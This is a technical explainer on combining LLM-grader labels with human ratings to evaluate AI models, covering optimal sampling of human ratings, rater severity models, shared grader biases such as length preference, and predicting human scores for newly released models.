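Human ratings are more useful where the grader is unreliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where r² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings used alone takes at least 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. In general, the best sampling rate for each group is proportional to √(1 − r²), which here means rating the second group almost twice as often.

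The saving over a uniform rate, which would take about 101 ratings, is modest. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, when r² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. When the values were 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. A poor allocation can waste far more ratings than a good one saves. Taking 150 ratings from the first group and 45 from the second would also reach the target, but would use about twice as many ratings as necessary.

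Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, extend this idea to individual outputs and include the cost of the grader. Each output has some chance π of getting a human rating. The estimate is the average, over all outputs, of

grader score + (human rating − grader score) / π,

where the second term is zero for outputs without a human rating. If an output had a 10% chance of selection and the human rating is 0.5 below the grader's score, the correction counts as −5, because it also stands in for about nine similar outputs that nobody rated. The estimate is therefore right on average for any selection rule, as long as the evaluator knows the chances and none of them is zero.

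With the same chance for every output, the best value is

π = √[(grader cost / human cost) × error / (variance − error)],

where "error" is the grader's average squared error and "variance" is that of the human ratings. Suppose a human rating costs 100 times as much as a grader label, and the error is 36% of the variance. Then π is 7.5%. A budget worth 400 human ratings would buy about 4,700 grader labels and 353 human ratings, which together are as precise as 865 human ratings. If the error is nearly as large as the variance, the best plan is to drop the grader and spend everything on people. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of outputs, whereas a benchmark with 1,000 prompts would run out.

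The active version makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error on each output, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the grader is typically wrong by 0.2 points on half the outputs and by 0.8 on the rest, and the human ratings have a variance of 1. If people rate a tenth of the outputs, the best plan is to rate 4% of the easy half and 16% of the hard half. The variance of the estimate is then about 22% lower than when people rate 10% of both halves.

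It is hard to find out where the grader is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly used the grader's own uncertainty to find these errors. In their best-known test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Arena prompts. With settings learned from comparisons between other models, active selection needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. It needed about 50% on a subset containing only the prompts where the grader was most or least certain. The improvement was smaller when they learned the settings from 200 fully labelled examples.

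In that test, the expensive rater was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it, so the test didn't save human ratings. A test on question answering did use human labels. Combining the two kinds of label at a fixed rate helped, but active selection added little because the grader estimated its own uncertainty poorly. Selection based on its true errors would often have done much better. The fixed rate improved on human labels alone in all the paper's experiments, so it is a sensible default.

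For the factor model, a good selection would instead cover a wide mix of factors, as in the example with 20 votes, and include outputs that bear on the comparisons the evaluator cares about. Maia Polo and colleagues leave this to future work. Choosing prompts by their representations doesn't bias the weights if the factor model is right. If it is wrong, the weights will fit the chosen prompts better than the others, so it would be wise to keep part of the budget for a random sample.

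### Disagreement between people

The analysis so far treats human ratings as interchangeable, and the factor model combines everyone into rater 0. But two people can rate the same output differently, which limits how well any grader can predict individual ratings. Suppose half the variance in ratings comes from differences between outputs and half from disagreement between people about the same output. A grader that predicted every output's average rating perfectly would still have an r² of only 0.5 with individual ratings. A low r² can therefore result from disagreement between people rather than a bad grader.

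Asking several people about each output reduces the effect of this disagreement, but a fixed number of ratings usually gives a more precise average when each rating covers a different output. With 400 ratings and the same half-and-half split, one rating on each of 400 outputs gives a variance of 1/400. Four ratings on each of 100 outputs give a variance of (0.5 + 0.5/4)/100, which is 2.5 times as large. Repeated ratings are more useful when the evaluator needs to check scores on particular prompts or measure how much people disagree.

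Part of the disagreement is severity, meaning that some people give lower ratings than others to everything. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for marking essays and oral exams, gives each rater a severity. In the version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which covers ratings of summaries from 1 to 5,

log(chance of rating c + 1 / chance of rating c) = quality − severity − dimension − threshold(c).

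"Quality" describes the summary and "severity" describes the rater. "Dimension" is higher for aspects on which high marks are harder to get, and the thresholds measure how hard it is to move up from each rating to the next. The formula compares neighbouring ratings, while the factor model's ordered logit compares all ratings below a cutoff with all those above it.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the dimension term is zero, and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A rater with a severity of 0 will give it 3.9 on average, and a rater with a severity of 1 will give it 3.0. Someone who knows the severities can remove this difference before comparing outputs. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) proposes such a correction, based on item response theory.

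The correction for rater severity works only if raters score some of the same outputs or are linked through other raters who do. Suppose one person rates only model A's outputs and averages 3.0, while another rates only model B's and averages 3.6. Model A may be worse, or its rater may be stricter. If both people also rate the same 20 outputs and the first person's average is again 0.6 lower, the difference in severity explains the gap.

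Even when raters score some of the same outputs, evaluators can estimate only how severe the raters are relative to each other. In the Rasch model, adding 1 to every rater's severity and every output's quality leaves all the ratings as likely as before. Evaluators therefore need a convention to fix the scale. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a method for choosing questions for a test of chart reading, sets the raters' average severity to zero. Under this convention, if the whole panel is strict, the model's estimates of output quality will be too low.

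### A few strict raters, or the wrong group

Suppose the 400 human ratings come from a few strict people. If each person is equally strict with every model, the factor model will learn higher cutoffs but much the same weights, so its predicted averages will be too low. This won't affect the ranking of models, but a statement such as "this model averages 3.0 with the public" will understate the public's rating. Side-by-side comparisons avoid the problem because a rater's strictness applies to both outputs and cancels out.

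The ranking can also go wrong if strict raters see more of one model's outputs. Suppose one rater is a full point stricter than the others and rates 60 of A's 100 outputs but 20 of B's. A's average falls by 0.6 and B's by 0.2, which creates a false gap of 0.4, larger than the ±0.28 margin on the difference. Assigning raters to outputs at random prevents this without requiring more ratings.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. In the next table, severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the total variance of ratings is 1, and the target is the average of all 400 ratings.

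| People | Ratings each | True 95% margin | Margin if every rating counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | ±0.31 | ±0.10 |
| 10 | 40 | ±0.21 | ±0.10 |
| 40 | 10 | ±0.13 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |

With four people, more ratings from each would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how typical those four are. The factor model's standard intervals correspond to the last column. An evaluator could calculate intervals that better reflect this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people, keeping all of each person's ratings, and refitting the human weights each time. This method works poorly with only a handful of people.

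Differences in taste are harder to deal with than differences in severity because they don't cancel in comparisons. In the earlier example with two factors, people's average weights were 1.0 and 0.6. Those averages could come from two groups: general users, who make up 80% of the population and have weights of 1.15 and 0.35, and specialists, who have weights of 0.4 and 1.6.

| Who supplies the votes | A's chance on prompt 1 | A's chance on prompt 3 |
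|---|---|---|
| General users | 71% | 60% |
| Specialists | 43% | 26% |
| A representative sample | 65% | 53% |

If the evaluator recruits only specialists, the factor model will estimate the specialists' weights and rank B above A on both prompts, although most of the population prefers A. Collecting ten times as many specialist votes would only narrow the intervals around the wrong answer. Correcting for severity wouldn't help, since the specialists are no stricter than anyone else. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because sampling outputs at random doesn't make the raters representative of the population.

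An evaluator who knows each rater's group and each group's share of the population can weight the votes to correct an unbalanced sample. Suppose general users make up 80% of the population and specialists the rest, but specialists cast 320 votes and general users only 80. Each general user's vote would then count 16 times as much as a specialist's. The result would depend mainly on those 80 votes, so it is much better to recruit the right mix at the start.

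The evaluator could also model groups of people separately rather than treating everyone as one rater. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues model differences between annotators directly, instead of treating disagreement as error, using item response theory with several hidden dimensions. The factor model could do something similar by giving each group its own row of weights, as it does for each grader. The representations of models and prompts would stay the same, so each additional group would add only ten weights and, for ratings from 1 to 5, four cutoffs. Each group would need enough ratings of its own to determine these 14 numbers.

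## How the results depend on the graders

Maia Polo and colleagues describe the factor model as robust to grader quality. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they say that grader labels help only if they correlate to some degree with human preferences and the graders are diverse enough, and that biases the graders share can affect the results. Both statements can be true, because calibration easily removes some kinds of grader error but hardly removes others.

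### Four kinds of grader error

Suppose people give good answers a 4 and poor ones a 2, whatever their length. Here are four ways in which graders could depart from that:

| | Short, good | Long, good | Short, poor | Long, poor | What removes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Random error | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | More grader labels |
| Constant offset | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Human single-output ratings |
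| Uneven length bias, grader 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Human ratings of long and short answers |
| Uneven length bias, grader 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | The same |
| Equal length bias in every grader | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Different graders, or a measure of length |

Random error averages out over repeated labels, without any human ratings. Correcting a mistake that a grader repeats every time requires other graders that don't make it.

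A constant offset between grader and human scores cancels out of every comparison. When people rate single outputs, the human cutoffs shift to account for it. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 100 human ratings are enough to estimate the offset to within 0.2 points.

With the uneven bias, both graders overrate long answers, so any ordinary average of their scores is also too high for those answers. But twice grader 2's score minus grader 1's score equals the human rating: 2 × 4.5 − 5 = 4 for the long, good answer and 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2 for the long, poor one. Human ratings of both long and short answers can reveal those weights. In the factor model, the disagreement between the graders appears as a length factor, and fitting to the human ratings gives it a weight of about zero.

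If every grader has the same length bias, their labels all follow the same pattern, and the human ratings can only rescale or shift it. The best straight-line correction predicts 3.4 for the short good answer and 4.2 for the long one, and 1.8 and 2.6 for the short and long poor answers, so long answers still score 0.8 too high relative to short ones. More human ratings would make the estimate of that line more precise but would not reduce the 0.8 gap. An evaluator who suspects a length bias can add length as a measured feature, as Bridge does, and then use the human ratings to remove the bias.

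An evaluator can therefore remove a bias that every grader shares, provided that some graders have more of it than others. But the closer the biases are in size, the more random error the combined score has. If each grader's score has an independent error of the same size, the combination with weights of 2 and −1 has five times the error variance of a single grader. If the two biases were 1 and 0.9 points instead of 1 and 0.5, the weights would have to be 10 and −9, and the error variance would be 181 times that of a single grader. Graders with nearly equal biases are therefore almost as unhelpful as identical ones unless the evaluator collects a very large number of labels.

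A grader whose labels are unrelated to human preferences does less harm, because the human weights on its patterns can be close to zero. It can still do some harm, since the first stage fits all the grader labels without using the human ratings. A large group of graders that respond mainly to formatting, for example, could take up several of the ten factors and leave too few for what people care about.

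### Adding and removing graders

Maia Polo and colleagues say that their method can make accurate estimates from graders that are each weak. To test this, they compare it with logistic regressions that each use one grader's labels. The input to each regression is the average of the grader's repeated labels for an output or pair. If the grader rates single outputs but people compare pairs, the input is the difference between the two outputs' averages.

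A single-grader regression has one weight and a few cutoffs, so it can correct the grader's offset and scale but not its length bias. Beating it would show that several graders are better than one, but not that the hidden factors are necessary, because an evaluator could also put all the graders' averages into one regression. On the Arena data, that regression would need 24 weights, compared with the factor model's ten, but fitting them is feasible with 500 votes. The comparison doesn't include this regression, which would be a harder baseline to beat.

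In another experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues varied the share of graders they used. For each share, they drew several random combinations of graders, fitted the model to 80% of the human ratings and measured the loss on the rest. The loss fell as the share grew, and it fell fastest at the lowest shares. They suggest that adding graders may eventually stop helping unless the new ones add enough diversity.

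The shape of that curve is weak evidence for their explanation, because each extra grader would help less than the last even if the graders' errors were unrelated.

| Graders averaged | Error variance, unrelated errors | Error variance, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 13% | 56% |
| 24 | 4% | 52% |

Both columns fall fastest at the start but level off at different values. A plot of the loss on human ratings can't easily show this difference, because disagreement among people also keeps the loss above zero. The experiment removed graders at random, and a random half of the BigGen Bench graders will usually include models from several companies. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen without a whole family of similar graders.

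### How diverse are personas of one model?

BigGen Bench has a more varied panel of graders than Gecko or Arena. Six of its 15 graders are versions of GPT-4, four are versions of Prometheus (an open model trained for grading), four are built on Llama 3.1 8B, and one is Claude. The Gecko and Arena graders are all personas of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Maia Polo and colleagues chose so they could collect hundreds of thousands of labels quickly. They expect their findings to hold for stronger graders, since the BigGen Bench panel includes GPT-4.1.

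Personas change what a grader is supposed to value, and for some biases that is enough to let human votes correct them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Flash-Lite on sets of 30 answers made up of true and false statements. Some of the answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Ranking the answers by Flash-Lite's preferences found 60% of the five best, and correcting for the added clauses raised this to 87%, although the test covered only three sets. Among the Arena personas, the "Meticulous Editor" removes waffle and the "Deep-Dive Researcher" rewards thoroughness. If the model follows those instructions, its preference for elaboration will vary between personas, and the human votes can correct for it.

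Personas can't add knowledge that the model lacks. If Flash-Lite can't detect a wrong date in an answer, its "Critical Fact-Checker" persona will probably miss the error too. All 24 graders would then overrate the answer by similar amounts, which is the case that calibration can't fix. GPT-4o mini's characters clustered in Watanabe and Sun's study, which is another reason to doubt that 24 personas give anything like 24 independent ratings.

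The ten models evaluated on the Arena data include Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Flash-Lite. If Flash-Lite is biased toward the style of Gemini models, that bias could affect all 24 graders, and therefore the estimate of how often Llama 3.3 70B could replace Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

Evaluators often take agreement among graders as a sign that they are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft Research, test that assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five graders, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer on three questions: whether it met the requirements of the task, whether the language was natural, and whether it contained unsupported claims. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

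| | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Natural language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For natural language, the model graders agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but agreement between graders and people was only 58% as high. The graders must therefore share a pattern that people don't. For task quality, which has verifiable requirements, agreement between graders and people was 88% as high as agreement among people.

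Averaging graders removes their separate errors and leaves the shared pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged up to five graders, extrapolated to an unlimited number of similar ones, and compared each average with the mean rating of two people. They report the results as angles, which convert to these correlations:

| | One grader | Five graders | Unlimited graders | One more person | Unlimited people |
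|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Natural language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

The last column follows from how well people agree, assuming their disagreements are independent. On unsupported claims, five graders were nearly as good as one extra person. Adding graders beyond five barely helps, while adding people would keep helping.

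Mukherjee and colleagues also weighted all the graders to fit the human ratings. The factor model is similar, because with ten or more sufficiently different graders, its human score is also a weighted sum of the graders' capability scores. On new answers, the weighted graders left 55% of the variance in the average human rating unexplained for task quality and about 80% for the other two questions.

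Part of the variance that Mukherjee and colleagues call unrecoverable is noise from averaging only three people's ratings. Under the same assumption as before, that noise makes up about 27% of the variance on task quality and 37% on the others. The graders therefore captured about 60% of the predictable variance on task quality and a third on the others. A plain average of the five graders would have captured nearly as much, so fitting the weights to human ratings added little. A larger and more varied panel might do better.

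### What rescaling fixed

The graders used a narrower range of scores than people did. Stretching the graders' scores to match the distribution of human ratings corrected the range but barely changed how well the scores agreed with people's.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested rescaling more directly on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They took two graders they had trained on human ratings and fitted a separate straight-line correction for each of four rating questions, using different numbers of human-rated answers.

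| Grader | No rescaling | 10 human-rated answers | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.112 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.154 | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.150 |

The figures are correlations with human ratings across all four questions together. On a single question, rescaling the scores along a straight line with a positive slope can't change the correlation. Across several questions, badly estimated lines can shift the questions' scores relative to each other, or even reverse the order of scores within one question. This is how rescaling with ten human-rated answers could lower both graders' correlations. With 160, rescaling slightly raised one grader's correlation and slightly lowered the other's.

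Putting up to three human-rated examples for each language and question in the prompt worked better, raising the correlation for the original, untrained Sarvam-M from 0.106 to 0.184. GPT-5.5, without examples, reached only 0.123. But human-rated examples in the instructions worked poorly in the Bridge experiments, so this remedy isn't dependable. The health ratings came from 15 people whose scores were pooled without recording who gave which, so nobody can tell how much of the low correlation comes from disagreement among them. In one set of health answers, graders looked for medical completeness while people gave more weight to whether the advice was affordable and reassuring, and rescaling a completeness score can't make it measure affordability.

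### Bias or quality?

If every grader prefers long answers, it might seem possible to estimate that preference from the grader's own comparisons and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible when each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. Suppose that a grader's votes put a long answer ahead of a short one by 0.8 on the log-odds scale. These explanations fit the votes equally well:

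| Quality lead of the long answer | Grader's preference for length |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 1.3 |

Comparing answers with each other can't separate the quality of long answers from the graders' preference for length. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every long answer and subtracting 0.5 from the length preference leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real grader votes, where changing the assumed length preference made no difference to the best possible fit. Using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change that.

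Statistical software will still return an estimate if the model includes a mild penalty on large values. Which of the explanations that estimate reflects depends on the penalty, and using it amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated. This is false on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, where people scored longer summaries higher. When Xu and colleagues subtracted the estimated length preference, the share of the best summaries that the ranking recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43 across 20 articles.

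The result was the opposite on LLMBar, a test whose worse answers are deliberately attractive. Correcting for length and formatting raised one grader's agreement with the correct choices from 58% to 86% on one group of pairs. Xu and colleagues fitted the correction to the correct choices, which supplied information that the graders' votes lack. In their simulations, correcting without such labels helped only when the correlation between quality and length was below a limit that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

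Human ratings play the same role in the factor model. If the graders' disagreements reveal a length factor, the evaluator can use human votes to give it a positive weight on data like SummEval and a weight near zero on data like LLMBar, without assuming in advance which is right. If all the graders reward length equally, the factor never appears and the evaluator faces the unsolvable problem again.

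Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the grader compare them. Because the content is the same, a grader that picks the long version 80% of the time has a length preference of 1.39 in log-odds. This measures the grader's preference but not people's, so it identifies a bias only if people are indifferent between the versions.

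The other remedy is to keep a correction only if it agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never kept a harmful correction in tests on 60 sets of answers, which puts the true rate of such mistakes at no more than about 6%. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, it kept a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

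Their experiments also show that a grader's bias is hard to describe in general terms. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, yet Bridge estimates that the same grader undervalues length. Both results can be true, because Bridge measures the grader's preference for length relative to people's, which may be even stronger. Noise in the grader's scores could also explain Bridge's result.

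Several of the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found all the best answers without any correction. This is encouraging for factual questions, although the test used only three sets of answers per model. Answer quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, so the result doesn't show that better models agree with people on matters of taste.

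### Modelling how graders differ

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, split each grader's scores into a multiple of a consensus and a remainder:

grader's score for a model = sensitivity × consensus score + structured disagreement.

The consensus is the average of all the graders' scores. If a grader has a sensitivity of 2, the gaps between its scores are twice as wide as those in the consensus, so its verdicts are more decisive but not necessarily more accurate. The disagreement part is a low-rank table whose patterns must be unrelated to the consensus. DIAL makes a similar split and then uses human votes to weight the parts, whereas this method needs no human votes.

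Yu and colleagues give the example of three answers to a coding problem. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| General grader 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| General grader 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The consensus puts the answer with the bug first. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes would do the same, and more votes would only make that ranking look more certain. The split at least shows that the expert disagrees, with a remainder of 1.0 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Nothing in the grader votes shows that the expert is the one to trust, but a few human votes between A and B would.

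On three public datasets, the method predicted 65% to 76% of held-out verdicts correctly, 6 to 8 percentage points more than simpler models. This is evidence that the disagreements are systematic, but it is not evidence that the consensus matches human opinion.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of a dominant bias by adding a source that always favoured the same group of models and cast about as many votes as all the other graders together. On the three public datasets, the correlation between their method's new ranking and its original one was 0.17, 0.23 and 0.62. For simpler methods it was between −0.27 and 0.06. On a fourth dataset, every method gave a correlation of about −0.33. Yu and colleagues accept that severe coordinated bias can distort the consensus. A panel made up mostly of one model's personas runs a similar risk, even if nobody intends it.

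### Placing graders on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* (2026), by Sachdeva and Boudol, uses human ratings as the fixed reference instead of a consensus. They studied hate speech in social media comments written by people, so their results may not carry over to ratings of AI outputs. They used annotations from 11,143 people to estimate how hateful each comment was and how hard it was to agree with each survey question. They then held those values fixed and used the many-facet Rasch model to estimate each AI model's severity, meaning how much it takes for the model to call a comment hateful.

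If a comment has a human-derived score of 1 and a yes-or-no question has a difficulty of 0, a rater of severity 0 will say yes 73% of the time. A grader that says yes 50% of the time in the same case has a severity of 1. To place another grader on the scale, researchers can have it rate comments whose scores are already known, so humans don't have to rate new ones. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations.

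Across 33 AI models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability, so stronger models tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. Replacing a grader with a newer model could therefore shift average scores even if the outputs stay the same. Refitting the cutoffs would correct this shift if it applied equally to everything. But Sachdeva and Boudol also found that graders differed from people in ways that depended on the survey question, the order of the questions and the group that a comment targeted, and a single severity number can't correct those differences.

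A scale fitted only to ratings from nine AI graders ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation of 0.92). The questions at the extreme end, about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, were much further apart than on the human scale. On those questions, a higher rating category could also be easier to reach than the one below it. Yet the graders agreed well with each other about violence, scoring 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. In the factor model, the corresponding warning sign would be two of a grader's cutoffs almost touching, which means the grader hardly ever uses the category between them.

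### Checking a particular set of graders

An evaluator can look for shared bias by comparing predictions with human ratings that the fit didn't use. The evaluator should average the errors separately for each prompt category and each family of evaluated models, because in an overall average a bias towards one kind of output can cancel a bias against another.

With 400 human ratings across four models, holding out a fifth of the ratings leaves 20 per model for testing. The margin is then about ±0.45 points, so only large biases would be detectable. A better method is to split the ratings into five parts and predict each part from a fit to the other four. This uses every rating as a test and reduces the margin to about ±0.2 points. A category of 20 prompts would have only about eight ratings and a margin of ±0.7 points, so small categories have to be merged before checking.

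The comparison by model family matters most when a grader and an evaluated model come from the same developer. In the Arena data, 16 of the 45 model pairs set a Gemini model against another company's. If the matches were spread evenly across pairs, a tenth of the votes would include about 180 of these matches, enough to detect a gap of about 8 percentage points between the predicted and actual win rates. With all the votes, the detectable gap would be about 2.4 points. Mukherjee and colleagues found no measurable favouritism in the three model families they tested, but they didn't test Gemini.

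Another check is to remove one family of graders, repeat both stages and see which conclusions change. On BigGen Bench, removing the six GPT-4 versions would leave nine graders. If a model's lead disappears, the lead depended on that family, and the evaluator should report this. The check is impossible on Gecko and the Arena data without new labels, because each has only one family of graders. A stable result doesn't prove that the graders are right, since families can share a bias. In Mukherjee and colleagues' health data, the most similar pair of graders was GPT-4o and a Qwen model, and the next two most similar pairs also came from different companies.

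If at least three people have rated the same outputs, the evaluator can also compare graders with people on equal terms, by leaving out each person in turn and comparing both that person and the graders with the average of the others. On task quality, the graders' correlation with single people was 0.42, lower than the 0.47 between two people. Their correlation with the average of three people was 0.52, but the average is a less noisy target than one person, so comparing 0.52 with 0.47 would unfairly favor the graders.

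The last comparison is between the factor model and a fit to the human ratings alone, which gives each model one strength for all prompts. Overall scores from the two fits should agree within their margins of error. If they don't, the human-only scores are safer because no grader bias can enter them. The factor model should also predict held-out human ratings better than the human-only fit does. If it doesn't, the graders haven't added useful information about individual prompts, and the evaluator should report only overall scores.

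## Scoring a new model that no human has rated

When a developer releases a model, graders can label thousands of its outputs before people have rated any. Maia Polo and colleagues use those labels, together with human ratings of other models, to predict how people would score the new one.

### From grader labels to a human score

1. Run the new model on the benchmark's prompts and have the same graders label its outputs.
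2. Find the abilities that best explain those labels. The first stage has already estimated the prompts' demands and the graders' weights, so only the new model's ten abilities are unknown. With Gecko's setup, a fifth image model would get about 160,000 new labels (32,000 single-output ratings and 128,000 comparisons with the other four).
3. Apply the human weights and cutoffs fitted to ratings of the other models.

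Suppose model C joins models A and B from the two-factor example. The grader's weights are 0.3 and 1.2, and its labels imply scores for C of 0.72 on prompt 1 (demands of 1.5 and 0.5) and 1.20 on prompt 2 (demands of 0.5 and 1.5). C's abilities θ1 and θ2 must then satisfy

0.45 θ1 + 0.60 θ2 = 0.72

0.15 θ1 + 1.80 θ2 = 1.20.

The solution is 0.8 and 0.6. With the human weights of 1.0 and 0.6, C's predicted human scores are 1.38 on prompt 1 and 0.94 on prompt 2. On both prompts, C scores between A (1.56 and 0.68) and B (0.90 and 1.10).

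This prediction assumes that people weigh C's qualities as they weighed A's and B's, so the same amount of factor 1 has the same effect on their ratings of each model. It also assumes that the grader scores C by the same standard as the other models. If the grader were more lenient with C, a grader score of 0.72 would correspond to lower abilities.

### The leave-one-out test

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by withholding every human rating of one model, keeping the graders' labels of its outputs, and predicting its results. They repeated the process for each model in turn. For side-by-side data, this meant withholding every human comparison that involved the model, which removed half of Gecko's votes and a fifth of Arena's if the votes were spread evenly over pairs. On BigGen Bench, withholding one model's ratings removed a quarter of the total.

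On BigGen Bench, the target was the new model's average human rating. On Gecko and Arena, it was the win-rate difference, the share of comparisons the new model won minus the share it lost. For example, a model with 50% wins, 20% ties and 30% losses has a difference of +0.20. The factor model predicts this difference by calculating the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss for each comparison, then averaging the results.

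Maia Polo and colleagues describe the predictions as precise and strongly correlated with the true values on all three benchmarks, but they only plot them and don't state an average error. On Gecko and Arena, the predictions got the sign of the win-rate difference right for most points. They conclude that the method preserves the pairwise order of the models, but that doesn't follow if the difference pools all opponents, as their definition suggests. The predictions could then rank two models with true differences of +0.05 and +0.30 in the wrong order and still get both signs right.

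The test is also small, with only 18 withheld models: four each from Gecko and BigGen Bench and ten from Arena. Twelve of them ranked between the best and worst models in their dataset. The test withheld the best model only three times, once per dataset. That case matters most for a new release, but there are no separate results for it. Eight of the ten Arena models also had at least one related model from the same company among the other nine.

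The test also includes no simpler method for comparison, such as one grader's average score with a straight-line correction, so it can't show whether the hidden factors improved the predictions.

### A larger test on Arena votes

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, withheld 20 Arena models in turn and did report errors. Their method, ANCHOR, gives each model one overall score instead of a score for each prompt. For each grader, it assumes that

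log-odds of preferring the new model = sensitivity × human score gap + bias from measured features.

The method learns each grader's sensitivity and bias from comparisons between older models, then assumes both stay the same for the new one. Suppose a grader prefers the new model to an older one 67% of the time, which is 0.7 in log-odds. If the new model's style accounts for 0.3 of that and the sensitivity is 0.8, the human score gap is (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.5, and people should prefer the new model 62% of the time.

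The data included 23,284 human votes and about 188,000 grader verdicts. The features were 12 numbers summarising the text of each response. These were the results for the withheld models:

| | ANCHOR | Human and grader votes pooled as if they were alike |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root-mean-square) error in score | 0.182 | 0.287 |
| Average width of 95% intervals | 0.367 | 0.738 |
| Intervals containing the human score | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

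An error of 0.182 changes the predicted win rate in an even match by about 4.5 percentage points. ANCHOR placed models an average of 0.55 ranks from their positions in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the next best method.

The intervals were too narrow. About 19 of 20 should have contained the human score, and their average width of 0.367 implies a standard error of about 0.09, half the typical error. The human scores are also estimates, but with about 2,300 votes per model, their sampling error explains only a small part of the discrepancy. ANCHOR's intervals account for errors in the older models' scores and in the estimated grader biases. The factor model's intervals account only for uncertainty in the human weights and cutoffs, so they could easily be too narrow for a new model too.

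More grader labels can't make these intervals arbitrarily narrow. If every human score doubled and every grader's sensitivity halved, the grader verdicts would be just as likely as before, so only human votes can determine the scale. The exception is a gap of zero, which stays zero on any scale.

*JudgeArena* (2026) also combines existing human votes with grader comparisons of a new model and reports that it can simulate Arena ratings with high accuracy. According to Zhou and colleagues, it fits a single Bradley–Terry model to both kinds of vote, much like the pooled method in the table.

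The leave-one-out tests don't include models released in 2026. The newest models in Maia Polo and colleagues' Arena data date from mid-2025, and the 20 models in the ANCHOR test appear to come from the first public release of Arena votes, in 2023.

### Models stronger than any seen before

A new model is often better than all the models with human ratings. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, studied the related problem of predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a few questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Most of the methods learn from older models that have answered every question.

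In one test, they chose the new models at random. In the other, the older models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. These are the average errors of five of the methods, in percentage points:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
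| Low-rank completion of the score table | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For models similar to those it learned from, regression was much more accurate than the plain average. For stronger models, its error was about three times the plain average's, and quadrupling the number of questions barely helped. One likely reason is that the regression penalises large weights, which pulls its predictions towards the scores of the weaker models it learned from.

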